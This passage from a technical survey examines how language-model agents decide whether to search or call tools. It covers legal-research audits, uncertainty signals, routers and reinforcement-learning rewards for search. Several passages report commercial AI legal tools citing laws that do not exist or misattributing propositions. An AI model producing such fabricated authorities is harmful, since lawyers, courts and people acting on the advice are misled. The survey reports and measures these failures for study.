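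Demir also tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong option in 30% of these passages, but it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the passages where the right option was present. Accepting the best LLM's answer only when one of these probability models agreed halved the number of wrong citations, but it meant a person had to review more passages.

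### Audits of commercial research tools

Commercial legal research tools search professional databases, but they make similar mistakes. In an audit first published in 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested AI tools from Lexis and Westlaw, the two main US legal research companies. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that these tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Retrieval therefore reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

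The unemployment-law test in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, on which STARA scored 83%, also covered AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis. Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the 1,647 yes-or-no questions correctly, and Lexis's answered 64%. Westlaw's often reported laws that didn't exist. For example, it said that Alaska could deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, and cited unrelated sections. Lexis's tool erred in the opposite direction, missing 71% of the laws that did exist.

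The test may be somewhat unfair to the commercial tools. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, and Westlaw limits queries to 300 characters, so they had to leave out most of the background they gave the other systems. They also focused on STARA's apparent errors when they corrected the answer key, so the commercial tools may have been right more often than their scores suggest. Even so, the results give little reason to trust a legal answer just because it came from a specialist database.

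### What lawyers have to verify

In the United States, a lawyer who uses AI remains responsible for the result. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 stresses that lawyers must verify what these tools produce and supervise their use.

More specific rules are on the way. Demir describes the position in October 2026:

- California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that deal with hallucinated output. This rule applies to the courts themselves.
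- The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.
- Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing must represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

Courts already penalise unverified citations. Appellate courts have ordered lawyers to pay fees and fines and have referred them to the bar for discipline. Courts have also sanctioned people who represented themselves.

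Confirming that a case exists doesn't show that it supports the proposition it's cited for. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. Answers from professional research tools also need checking. Demir describes filings that came before a federal court in October 2026, whose author admitted relying on legal propositions from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

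An agent can speed up the lawyer's check, but the lawyer still has to do it. For each legal claim, the agent should supply a link, the passage it relies on, and the source's date and jurisdiction. If it finds no supporting source, it should mark the claim as unsupported instead of attaching the closest match.

### Default choices

These defaults are rules of thumb for when the context doesn't already contain sufficient legal authority. A developer who has measured p, f and b for a type of question should use those values instead.

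| Type of question | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General explanation of settled law, for someone who won't act on it | Answer | The model probably knows it, and nobody needs a citation |
| Exam-style problem that applies settled law to given facts | Answer | Retrieval barely changed bar exam accuracy |
| Current rate, deadline or threshold, or whether a rule is still in force | Retrieve from an official source | The law may have changed since training |
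| Exact wording of a provision | Retrieve | Models reproduce old versions and confuse article numbers |
| Full legal opinion on a set of facts | List the likely provisions, then retrieve each one | The opinion improves a little and its citations improve more |
| The same rule in many states or countries | Retrieve the law of each separately | Survey tools invent some laws and miss others |
| Authorities that conflict | Retrieve them, set out the conflict and suggest a lawyer's review | Models in Legal Research Bench passed on only 20% of questions that required reconciling authorities |
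| Answer that depends on a fact only the user has | Ask, then retrieve if needed | The fact may determine which law applies |
| Advice that someone will act on, even if the law is settled | Retrieve an authority for each legal claim | The reader needs to be able to check it |
| Text for a court filing | Retrieve every authority, and have a lawyer read each one | The person who signs the filing is responsible for it |
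| Claim for which searches find no supporting source | Abstain on that claim and report the failed search | Models tend to pick a similar but wrong authority |

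## Estimating whether the model already knows the answer

When the context doesn't contain the answer, p depends on the model's parametric knowledge. An LLM has no list of the facts it has learned, so a router has to rely on indirect signs, such as the model giving two words similar probabilities or producing a different answer on a second attempt.

| Signal | What the router needs | Extra cost per question |
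|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether it needs to search, or how confident it is | The model's text output | One short reply |
| Probabilities of the words in a draft answer | Token probabilities | A draft of about 20 tokens, or a whole answer |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text output, with random sampling | Five to ten answers |
| Agreement between a direct answer and one based on a passage the model wrote itself | Text output | Two answers and a passage |
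| A classifier that reads the model's activations | The model's internal values | Under a millisecond, after training on labelled questions |

Developers who use a commercial model need to check whether its interface returns probabilities for tokens, which are words or parts of words. Activations are normally available only to people who run the model themselves.

Researchers often compare signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong unaided has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen question it gets right. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four pairs of a wrong and a right answer are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,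 so a signal can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it needs to search, but the usefulness of its reply varies greatly between models. *Decide Then Retrieve* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five sets of general-knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-7B asked for a search on only 0.1% of them, although always searching raised its accuracy from 23% to 36%. The larger Qwen2.5-72B asked for a search on 51.4% and got 38.5% right, almost as many as the 38.8% it got by always searching. The paper treats this as a weak result because its own method reached 40.5%, but that method also used a better search procedure.

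A router can also use whether the model searches when given a search tool. Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, let Llama 3.1 8B search a mathematics collection while it worked on the 500 problems of MATH-500. It searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest. It answered 63.7% of the problems correctly when it did not search, while the same model with no search tool scored 44.2% on the full set.

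That comparison makes the signal look better than it is, because the unsearched problems were easier. Searching corrected 25 wrong answers and made 25 correct ones wrong. It follows from these figures that the model with no search tool was right on about 53% of the problems that the other version left unsearched, and on about 30% of the rest. So the model did tend to skip searching on problems it was better at. Retrieval can't explain why accuracy on the unsearched problems was higher still, at 64% rather than 53%, in the version with the search tool, since neither version searched on them. The different prompt is a more likely cause.

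### The probabilities of its first words

Before it writes each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write, and converts the logits into probabilities. Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, use these numbers in a method called TARG. The model drafts the first 20 tokens of an answer with no retrieved text. The system gives each token an uncertainty score, averages the scores, and retrieves if the average is above a threshold. They compared three scores:

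- Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, where p is here a token's probability. It is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.
- The margin score is e<sup>−g/3</sup>, where g is the gap between the two highest logits. It is 1 when the top two tokens tie, and it approaches 0 as one pulls ahead.
- The disagreement score uses five random drafts. At each position, it is 1 minus the share of drafts that have the most common token there.

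If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the margin score is 0.38. At 0.50 and 0.45, it is 0.97. Contrary to what the paper states, a threshold on this score is equivalent to a threshold on the average gap only for a single token. For example, gaps of 0 and 6 have the same average as two gaps of 3, but their average score is 0.57 rather than 0.37. One token with a very small gap therefore raises the score more than two with moderate gaps, which is useful when the answer is a name or date that takes up only a few tokens of the draft.

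Wang and colleagues conclude that the margin holds up best in newer models. Training a model to follow instructions tends to concentrate its probability on one token, so entropy is low even for many wrong answers and separates them poorly from right ones. They recommend the margin by default and disagreement when searches must be very rare. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA:

| Rule | Questions searched | Accuracy |
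|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 80.8% |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 67.6% |
| Entropy | 52.4% | 74.4% |
| Margin | 0.1% | 83.8% |
| Disagreement | 0.1% | 83.6% |

This is weak evidence against entropy. Retrieval did a lot of harm here, so any signal that triggered retrieval on half the questions would probably have looked bad. Searching on one question in a thousand also can't raise accuracy by three points, so something else must have differed between the runs.

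A test on Natural Questions used two models, two search tools and a more realistic search rate of about 15%. The margin rule scored 1.2 to 3.8 points above never retrieving in all four combinations. The source of the gain is still unclear, because for one combination the paper reports the same accuracy, 57.6%, in another table at a search rate of only 0.8%.

*Decide Then Retrieve* scores the whole answer instead of its opening. Its uncertainty is

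u = −(1/T) log P(answer | question),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. A value of 0.01 corresponds to an average token probability of about 99%. The system keeps the direct answer if u is no higher than a threshold and searches otherwise. With a threshold of 0.01, the 7B model still searched on 83.9% of questions and the 72B model on 70.5%.

When Chen and colleagues removed this trigger and always searched, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 37.8% for the 7B model and from 40.3% to 39.8% for the 72B model. The trigger therefore saved searches without reducing accuracy. Most of the method's advantage over ordinary retrieval came from searching with both the question and a passage written by the model. Chen and colleagues also found that retrieval reduced accuracy on the answers with the lowest uncertainty, as the threshold rule predicts for questions with a high p.

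### Agreement among repeated answers

A model's answers to a repeated question should stay the same if it has learned the fact, and will often vary if it hasn't. Suppose the question is when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The router sends it to the model ten times without retrieved text and with random sampling on, since the answers would otherwise normally be identical. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "1494" and "in June 1494".

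Suppose seven of ten answers are 1494, two are 1492 and one is 1479. TARG's disagreement score, applied to whole answers, is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The router could instead calculate the share of answer pairs that agree. Ten answers make 45 pairs, of which 21 agree on 1494 and one agrees on 1492, so the share is 22/45, or about 0.49.

| Sizes of the groups | Disagreement | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
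| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Ten different answers | 0.9 | 0 |

To estimate p from the 0.7 share, the developer runs the same procedure on questions with known answers and selects those where seven of the ten answers agreed. If the most common answer was right on 60% of them, p is 0.6. With the illustrative rates used earlier for the threshold, the router should search if the developer weights an error 100 times as heavily as a search, and answer directly if the developer weights it only twice as heavily.

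Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model would give a particular answer. If seven of them agree, the long-run rate for that answer could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. More samples narrow the range but take more compute. The method suits short factual answers best, because long ones take a lot of compute to generate repeatedly and are hard to group.

In *PAIRS* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the model answers the question directly, writes a passage that might help, and answers again with that passage in the prompt. If the two answers match, the system returns that answer; otherwise, it searches using both the question and the passage.

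With Qwen2.5-7B, the answers differed on 75.5% of questions across six datasets, so the system skipped about a quarter of the searches. It got 35.0% of the questions right, compared with 33.7% for ordinary retrieval. When the system always searched, using its own search method, it got 35.6% right, so skipping searches lowered accuracy by about half a point. On one dataset, WebQuestions, skipping searches raised accuracy by a point.

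In one example, the model had to compare the birth dates of Ava DuVernay and Am Rong. The passage it wrote gave both dates correctly, while an ordinary search found only DuVernay's and led to a wrong answer.

Asking the same question repeatedly can't expose an error that the model makes consistently. If it has learned the wrong year for a treaty, it may give that year every time. In *PAIRS*, it may also write the wrong year into the passage and then repeat it. Chen and colleagues tried to limit such errors by always searching when the answer contained a number. This raised the share of questions searched to 78.1% but improved accuracy by only 0.1 points.

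### Plain estimates against elaborate methods

More elaborate systems don't necessarily make better decisions. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight published retrieval systems with 27 standard uncertainty estimates, using Llama 3.1 8B throughout and 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each estimate, they trained a simple classifier to decide from the score whether to search once.

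The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of searches per question. 2WikiMultiHopQA consists of questions that need several facts.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) |
| AdaptiveRAG, which classifies questions by complexity | 49.6% (0.98) | 62.8% (0.54) | 45.4% (2.64) |
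| DRAGIN, which monitors token probabilities while writing | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| Rowen Hybrid, which compares answers across languages and models | 49.4% (7.27) | 65.6% (6.93) | 44.4% (7.85) |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 51.2% (0.58) | 64.6% (0.22) | 37.6% (0.97) |
| Average entropy | 49.8% (0.88) | 65.0% (0.30) | 37.8% (0.93) |

On the first two datasets, systems using the plain estimates did about as well as the elaborate systems and made far fewer searches. With 500 questions, a two-point difference could easily be chance. The paper describes the results on multi-step questions as comparable too, which is generous for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the best elaborate systems were about seven points ahead. A system that can search only once is at a disadvantage on such questions, however well it judges whether to search.

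The reduction in model calls is less certain. Rowen Hybrid made 53 to 80 calls per question, while the results table lists two or fewer for every plain estimate. The figure for the similarity of repeated answers matches one draft plus one call per search, so it seems to omit the calls that generate the repeated answers. Entropy needs no repeated answers, so its low call count is accurate.

AUROC measures how well each method recognised the questions that the model could answer unaided, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The five plain estimates that the paper examines most closely scored between 0.57 and 0.74. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA but an AUROC of only 0.52 there, so its good answers must have come mainly from what it did with its searches. SeaKR, which examines the model's internal states, scored 0.78 on TriviaQA but 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

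These results also complicate TARG's case against entropy. In the same Llama model, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74 and was one of the best signals. The results may differ because Moskvoretskii and colleagues included example answers in the prompt, which encourage the model to reply with just the answer, while TARG's 20-token draft may open with stock phrases. A developer should test both signals on the actual prompt before choosing.

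Classifiers trained on one dataset and used on another usually lost less than 4% of their accuracy on the questions, but they tended to search more often. They also became worse at recognising which questions the model could answer unaided.

### Reading the model's activations

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text, reveal when it needs a tool. The paper's benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks at three levels of difficulty. Fifteen have tasks that normally need one step, and the other three have tasks with three dependent steps. The 2,700 test tasks are divided equally between three categories.

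| Category | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 20 + 20 | Arithmetic with numbers in the billions and trillions |
| Knowledge | The capital of France | A fact about an invented organisation |
| Following a procedure | The output of a one-line program | The output of a program with 20 rounds of calculation |

Of the benchmark's tasks, only some of the knowledge tasks resemble the decision to retrieve. Three of the five single-step knowledge environments test knowledge of general facts, the years of historical events and facts about games. The other two involve hashes (codes computed from a piece of text) and ciphers. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can carry out an operation rather than whether it knows a fact.

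The researchers had each model attempt the tasks without tools, then labelled the tool unnecessary for the tasks it solved and necessary for those it failed. On average, the six models solved 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones. Like Adapt-LLM's training labels, these labels don't show whether the tool would have helped, but here the tools reliably supply what the model is missing.

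The models were Qwen3 and Llama 3 versions with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. When they could choose whether to use tools, they used them far too often. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool use reduced both unnecessary and necessary calls. When Qwen3-14B was told that tools were expensive, its calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks fell from 2,211 to 1,020, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

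The next table shows results on the single-step tasks, averaged across all six models. The last two columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points, divided by the number of calls saved per task.

| Method | Calls saved per task | Accuracy lost | Loss per saved call, easy tasks | Loss per saved call, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: use tools only if necessary | 0.06 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 44.4 |
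| Prompt: tools are expensive | 0.46 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| Same prompt, reasoning first about whether a tool is needed | 1.00 | 19.7 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| Probe&Prefill | 0.48 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The third row partly reflects a formatting failure. When prompted to reason first, the two Llama models described planned tool calls but almost never produced a valid one.

Probe&Prefill is the researchers' own method. It works in three steps:

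1. As the model finishes reading the task, the program copies the activations at the last token from every layer. This gives about 59,000 numbers for the smallest model and 664,000 for the largest.
2. A logistic regression, trained on 900 labelled tasks, converts them into a probability that the model needs a tool.
3. The program compares this probability with a threshold and writes the first sentence of the model's reply, which says either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model continues from there.

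This kind of classifier is called a probe. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model. With a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

That average combines very different results. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points and Qwen3-32B lost 4.0, while Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. The Llama models often ignored the opening sentence. Forcing the format of the reply gave the program more control over them but reduced accuracy at most thresholds.

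Sun and colleagues also tried three simpler signals for choosing Qwen3-4B's opening sentence. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe, 87.1% when the model was asked whether it could solve the task alone, and 85.6% with the probability that its first token would begin a tool call. The third signal, the model's stated confidence from 0 to 100, was too coarse for fine control because so many tasks received the same score that three different cut-offs gave identical results.

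The probe was less accurate on ordinary questions. On six question-answering datasets, probes trained on examples from the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. On HotpotQA, the method cut searches from 802 to 404 for 250 questions, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches further, to 367, with no change in accuracy. Much of the reduction therefore didn't depend on detecting which questions needed a search. On Natural Questions, the probe cut searches by only 6%, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

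### Does the model "already know"?

The paper's title claims more than its probe can establish. The activations represent the task the model has just read, so a classifier can use anything in the wording that predicts failure. Hard tasks contain 12-digit numbers, invented names and labels such as "custom hash". A person who had seen the model's results could predict its failures from the same clues, so predicting them doesn't show that the model knows its own limits.

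Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that the probe detects more than difficulty. Its AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 within each difficulty level. A second probe, trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, gave 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original at a similar number of calls (about 0.46 per task). But the original probe also had more training examples, including all the medium tasks. Each difficulty level mixes 15 kinds of task, so a probe could do well within a level by learning which kinds the model tends to fail. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface clues. Their comparisons don't include a classifier that reads only the task text, which would be a useful control.

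Even if the activations contain information about the model's ability, the model may not use it when choosing whether to call a tool. It is therefore safer to say that the model's failures are predictable from its activations than to say that "the model already knows". A probe that relies on surface clues can still prevent unnecessary calls, but it is likely to fail when the clues change. For example, it may rate a question about an obscure person as hard when the model has learned the answer, or a question about a famous statute as easy when the legislature has just amended it.

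### When the model's knowledge is out of date

Every signal here can mislead when a statute is amended after the model's training ends. If the tenant whose required notice period doubled hasn't pasted in the new act, the model may give the old period ten times out of ten, with a wide margin on every token. If it writes a passage first, that passage will probably state the old period too. The signals correctly indicate that the model learned the old rule well, but they don't detect that the rule has changed.

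A legal router should therefore apply the defaults from the previous section first, no matter how confident the model seems. It can use an uncertainty signal for questions about settled law, where a confident answer is more likely to be right.

The labelled questions used to calibrate a signal also go out of date. If the law changes, an answer that was right when the developer built the set may be wrong, and the estimate of p will then be too high. The developer should update the answers when the law changes and recalibrate whenever the model changes. The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so developers shouldn't reuse their thresholds for a late-2026 model.

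## Building the decision into the agent

A developer can put the routing decision in the instructions the model reads, in a separate program that runs before the model, or in the model itself through training. The choice depends mainly on what the developer can change and measure.

| Design | What it requires | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Control of the prompt | The question itself shows that a search is needed, as with a request for a current tax rate |
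| Separate router | Past cases or labelled questions similar to the real ones | The developer can't retrain the model, or the options differ greatly in cost |
| Training the model | Access to the model's parameters, thousands of questions with known answers, and computing power | The agent handles many similar questions and must choose again after every search |

### Written instructions

Prompt instructions are the design that takes the least work to set up and change. The web search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered developers in 2025 let the model read the request and decide whether to search. Developers can influence that decision through the prompt.

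An instruction works best when it names something the model can detect in the question, as in "Search before stating any current rate, deadline or threshold." A developer could write most of the legal defaults given earlier in this form. "Search only if you need to" is much weaker because the model has to assess its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that prompts of this kind reduced necessary tool calls as well as unnecessary ones.

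Hand-written rules also cover only the situations their author thought of. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of prompted search agents in general, arguing that they follow fixed workflows and can't adapt to unfamiliar kinds of task.

### A router that learns from past cases

A separate router can be a popularity threshold or a classifier that reads the model's activations, as in earlier sections, or another LLM that looks up how similar questions went before. BoundaryRouter, from *Learning Agent Routing from Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is an LLM router of this kind. It chooses between a plain model (GPT-4o) and a much slower research agent that can search.

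The router uses a store of 87 questions, each saved with both systems' answers and the time each took. When a new question arrives, the router retrieves the most similar cases. A routing model then follows a written checklist to compare the stored answers and times, and picks a system. A developer can build the store without labelled data because it doesn't record which answers were right, but the routing model therefore has to guess which ones were.

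The table shows results on new questions.

| System | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model for every question | 64% | 4.5 seconds |
| BoundaryRouter | 77% | 92 seconds |
| Agent for every question | 87% | 232 seconds |

The paper's main claim is that the router performs 28.6% better than the plain model and takes 60.6% less time than the agent. The 28.6% is an average over three test sets, one of which is the router's own store of cases and another a paraphrase of that store. On the third set, which contains new questions, the improvement was about 20%.

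Even that result may not require judging individual questions. The test mixes exam questions from the MMLU collection with multi-step research tasks from GAIA. According to the paper's figures, a router that sent every MMLU question to the plain model and every GAIA task to the agent would have been right 79% of the time and taken 138 seconds on average. BoundaryRouter was faster but no more accurate.

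How much past cases helped also depended on the routing model. Wang and colleagues compared BoundaryRouter with a prompt that only described what the two systems are good at. They scored the choices from 0 to 1 by averaging F1 scores for each system and each collection.

| Routing model | All three test sets: description only | All three test sets: BoundaryRouter | New questions: description only | New questions: BoundaryRouter |
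|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Only GPT-5 gained on new questions, so past cases are most useful when users keep asking similar things, as they might at a company's help desk.

The scoring also counts the agent as the right choice when both systems fail, although retrieval is needless in those cases by the definitions used here. A router that could abstain might do better. Because both systems have already answered the same questions, a developer could add correctness labels to the stored cases and use them to estimate f and b for each type of question.

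### Choosing among memory stores

A router may also have to decide where to look. Gaikwad (2026), in *Did You Check the Right Pocket?*, tested this with an agent that has four memory stores: the current conversation, a list of facts about the user, summaries of past conversations, and full transcripts. The router picks the stores before the agent reads anything. In principle, it should pick the set with the highest value of

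expected accuracy − λ × (total cost of reading the stores),

where λ sets how much accuracy a given saving is worth.

Gaikwad gave GPT-4o-mini 150 questions under 12 policies, including these five.

| Stores read | Accuracy | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice for each question | 86.7% | 299 |
| Always the conversation, facts and summaries | 84.7% | 591 |
| All four | 81.3% | 787 |
| Always the facts and summaries | 74.0% | 406 |
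| Rule-based router's choice | 70.7% | 379 |

The ideal choice of stores used 62% fewer tokens than reading all four and was more accurate, partly because old notes can mislead. When asked for the user's current manager, the model with all four stores sometimes named the previous one, who appeared in a summary of an earlier conversation. It consistently gave the right name when it had only the list of facts.

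The ideal choice relies on labels that a real router wouldn't have. Gaikwad's deployable router looked for cues such as "before" or "list all", and read the facts and summaries when it found none. It did slightly worse than reading those two stores every time. In a separate test on 1,000 synthetic questions, the same router included every necessary store 94% of the time, so a good score for choosing stores didn't lead to good answers.

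The ideal choice also improves accuracy only slightly, by eight questions out of 150. Six of those eight came from a group of 50 questions with longer stores, and the model scored 38% on that group with no memory text. The reduction in token use is much clearer. Until a developer has a tested router, always reading the three most useful stores is the safer choice.

### Why training can make an agent search too much or too little

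In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each training question several times, and a program gives every attempt a score called a reward. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer after five searches gets the same reward as one after none. Searching then carries no penalty, so, as Zeng and colleagues point out, even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies it. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with this reward. Within 50 training steps, it was searching in almost every attempt. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

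The obvious remedy is to penalize each search, for example by setting the reward for a right answer to 1 − 0.05 × the number of searches. A lucky guess then earns 1, and a right answer found with one search earns 0.95. The penalty needn't discourage useful searches. If searching once raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 60%, the expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.57.

A penalty for each search can affect training more than its size suggests. GRPO, a common training method, takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward for that question, and divides by the standard deviation. When every attempt is right, the rewards differ only because of the number of searches, and the division cancels the size of the penalty. A penalty of 0.05 then discourages searching as strongly as a penalty of 0.5. A model that can't yet tell which questions it can answer without searching may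 learn to search less on every question.

Experiments suggest that this happens. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed charge, searches fell sharply, accuracy was lower than with the correctness-only reward, and training collapsed around step 250. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with the 0.05 charge. When the model chose not to search, it was right only 36% of the time on average across seven question sets.

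### AdaSearch: learning to answer, then learning to choose

AdaSearch avoids penalizing searches by training the model separately to answer questions and to decide whether to search. The study used 8,192 questions, half of which the model usually got right without searching before this training.

In the first stage, the model practices answering each question under two prompts, one that forbids searching and one that allows it. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Training compares attempts only with others under the same prompt, so the model gets better at answering both with and without search but doesn't learn to prefer either.

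In the second stage, the program measures how often the model now answers each question correctly without searching. It labels the question "yes", meaning the model can answer alone, if that rate is at least 50%, and "no" otherwise. The model then practices reasoning about whether it knows enough and answering yes or no, with a reward of 1 for matching the label. In use, the model makes this choice first, and the program then gives it the prompt for that choice.

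Lin, Chen and colleagues compared AdaSearch with several other training methods, including IKEA, which dates from 2025. With their settings and a limit of three searches, a right answer under IKEA receives a reward of 1.20 without a search, 1.13 after one and 1.00 after three. A wrong answer receives 0.05 if the model searched and nothing if it didn't. So when every attempt at a question fails, IKEA gives a higher reward to those that searched, whereas a flat penalty treats them all alike.

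The table shows the average share of exactly right answers on the seven sets of questions.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| No search allowed | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Flat charge per search | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 37.5% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 39.0% |
| Search-R1, which rewards only right answers | 38.1% | 40.7% |

AdaSearch searched 34% to 38% less than Search-R1 and was about two points less accurate. It also scored best overall on deciding whether to search. Its lead over IKEA with Qwen came from multi-step questions, while IKEA did better on all three sets of simple factual questions.

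AdaSearch still has a serious problem with missed retrieval. When the Qwen version chose not to search, it was right only 45% of the time on average. This is partly because, with a 50% cut-off, the model is meant to answer alone even on questions it gets wrong half the time. Raising the cut-off made the model search more and answer more accurately. A developer should therefore use the threshold rule to set the cut-off, based on how bad an error is compared with an extra search. Like Adapt-LLM's labels, AdaSearch's also don't account for whether a search would help.

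### SAAS: charging only for searches beyond what was needed

SAAS keeps the charge but applies it selectively. For each training question, the model makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search available. The program then sorts the question into one of three groups:

- **No search needed:** at least two of the four attempts without search were right. Every search costs 0.05.
- **Search needed:** no attempt without search was right, but at least one with search was. The program finds the right attempt with the fewest searches and charges 0.05 for each search beyond that number.
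- **Unclear:** anything else. Searches are free.

The basic reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the wording of the model's answer overlaps with that of the reference answer. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers.

Suppose a model tries the earlier question about where the director of *Home Alone* was born, and all four attempts without search fail. With search available, three attempts are right, after two, three and five searches, and one is wrong after a single search. The fewest searches in a correct attempt is two, so the attempt with five is penalized for three extra searches and gets a reward of 1 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.85. The last column shows the rewards for the same attempts if the model had been able to answer without search.

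| Attempt | Flat charge | SAAS, search needed | SAAS, no search needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after 2 searches | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Right after 3 searches | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Right after 5 searches | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Wrong after 1 search | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When search is needed, the average reward in this example is 0.70. Even the attempt with five searches scores above that, so training makes it more likely, though by less than the shorter correct attempts. If the fourth attempt were also correct, training would make the five-search attempt less likely.

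One weakness is that the successful attempt with the fewest searches may have been lucky. If the model searched once and then guessed the country correctly, another attempt that looked up both the director and the birthplace would be penalized for its second search.

SAAS starts penalizing searches only after accuracy has stopped improving, so that the model first learns to use the search tool. It also re-sorts the questions as the model changes. In a preliminary experiment by Tang and colleagues, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. With Qwen2.5-3B, penalizing searches from the start lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, and sorting the questions only once, before training, lowered it to 42.8%.

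Averaged over seven sets of questions, SAAS compares as follows with the same kind of training without a charge.

| Model | Reward for the answer only | SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5%, 2.26 searches | 45.8%, 1.13 searches |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2%, 2.94 searches | 48.7%, 0.97 searches |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6%, 2.21 searches | 52.8%, 1.25 searches |

SAAS had higher average accuracy than the other published methods with the 3B model, beating HiPRAG, which rewards individual search steps, by 2.2 points. With the 7B model, HiPRAG was 1.1 points more accurate than SAAS but made more than twice as many searches.

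SAAS loses more accuracy on harder questions than its average suggests, though Tang and colleagues describe it as maintaining accuracy. With the 7B model, accuracy barely changed on TriviaQA but fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA. Across all seven sets, SAAS saved about two searches per question and lost 1.5 points of accuracy. Under the threshold rule, that trade is worthwhile if an error is less than about 130 times as bad as a search. On HotpotQA, the limit drops to about 50 times. An error in legal advice that someone will act on could easily be worse than that.

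SAAS also leaves plenty of needless searching. The 7B model still searched on 46% of the questions it could answer alone, down from 100%.

### Search-G1: rewarding the use of evidence

An agent can search when it needs to, ignore what it finds, and still guess the right answer. Neither AdaSearch nor SAAS detects this. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward that depends on both whether the model needed evidence and whether its answer relied on it.

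Two probes of the model's activations provide the estimates. The first uses activations from the prompt to estimate s, the chance that the model could answer without searching. The second uses activations from the finished answer to estimate d, the chance that the answer would change if the retrieved text were missing. To train the probes, the researchers run a copy of the model on 300 separate questions. They get labels for s by having it answer with search disabled, and labels for d by deleting the retrieved text from completed attempts and having it answer again.

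The rewards are:

- right answer without searching: 1 + 0.5s
- right answer after searching: 1 + 0.6d(1 − s), minus 0.02 if the model searched more than once
- wrong answer: 0.05
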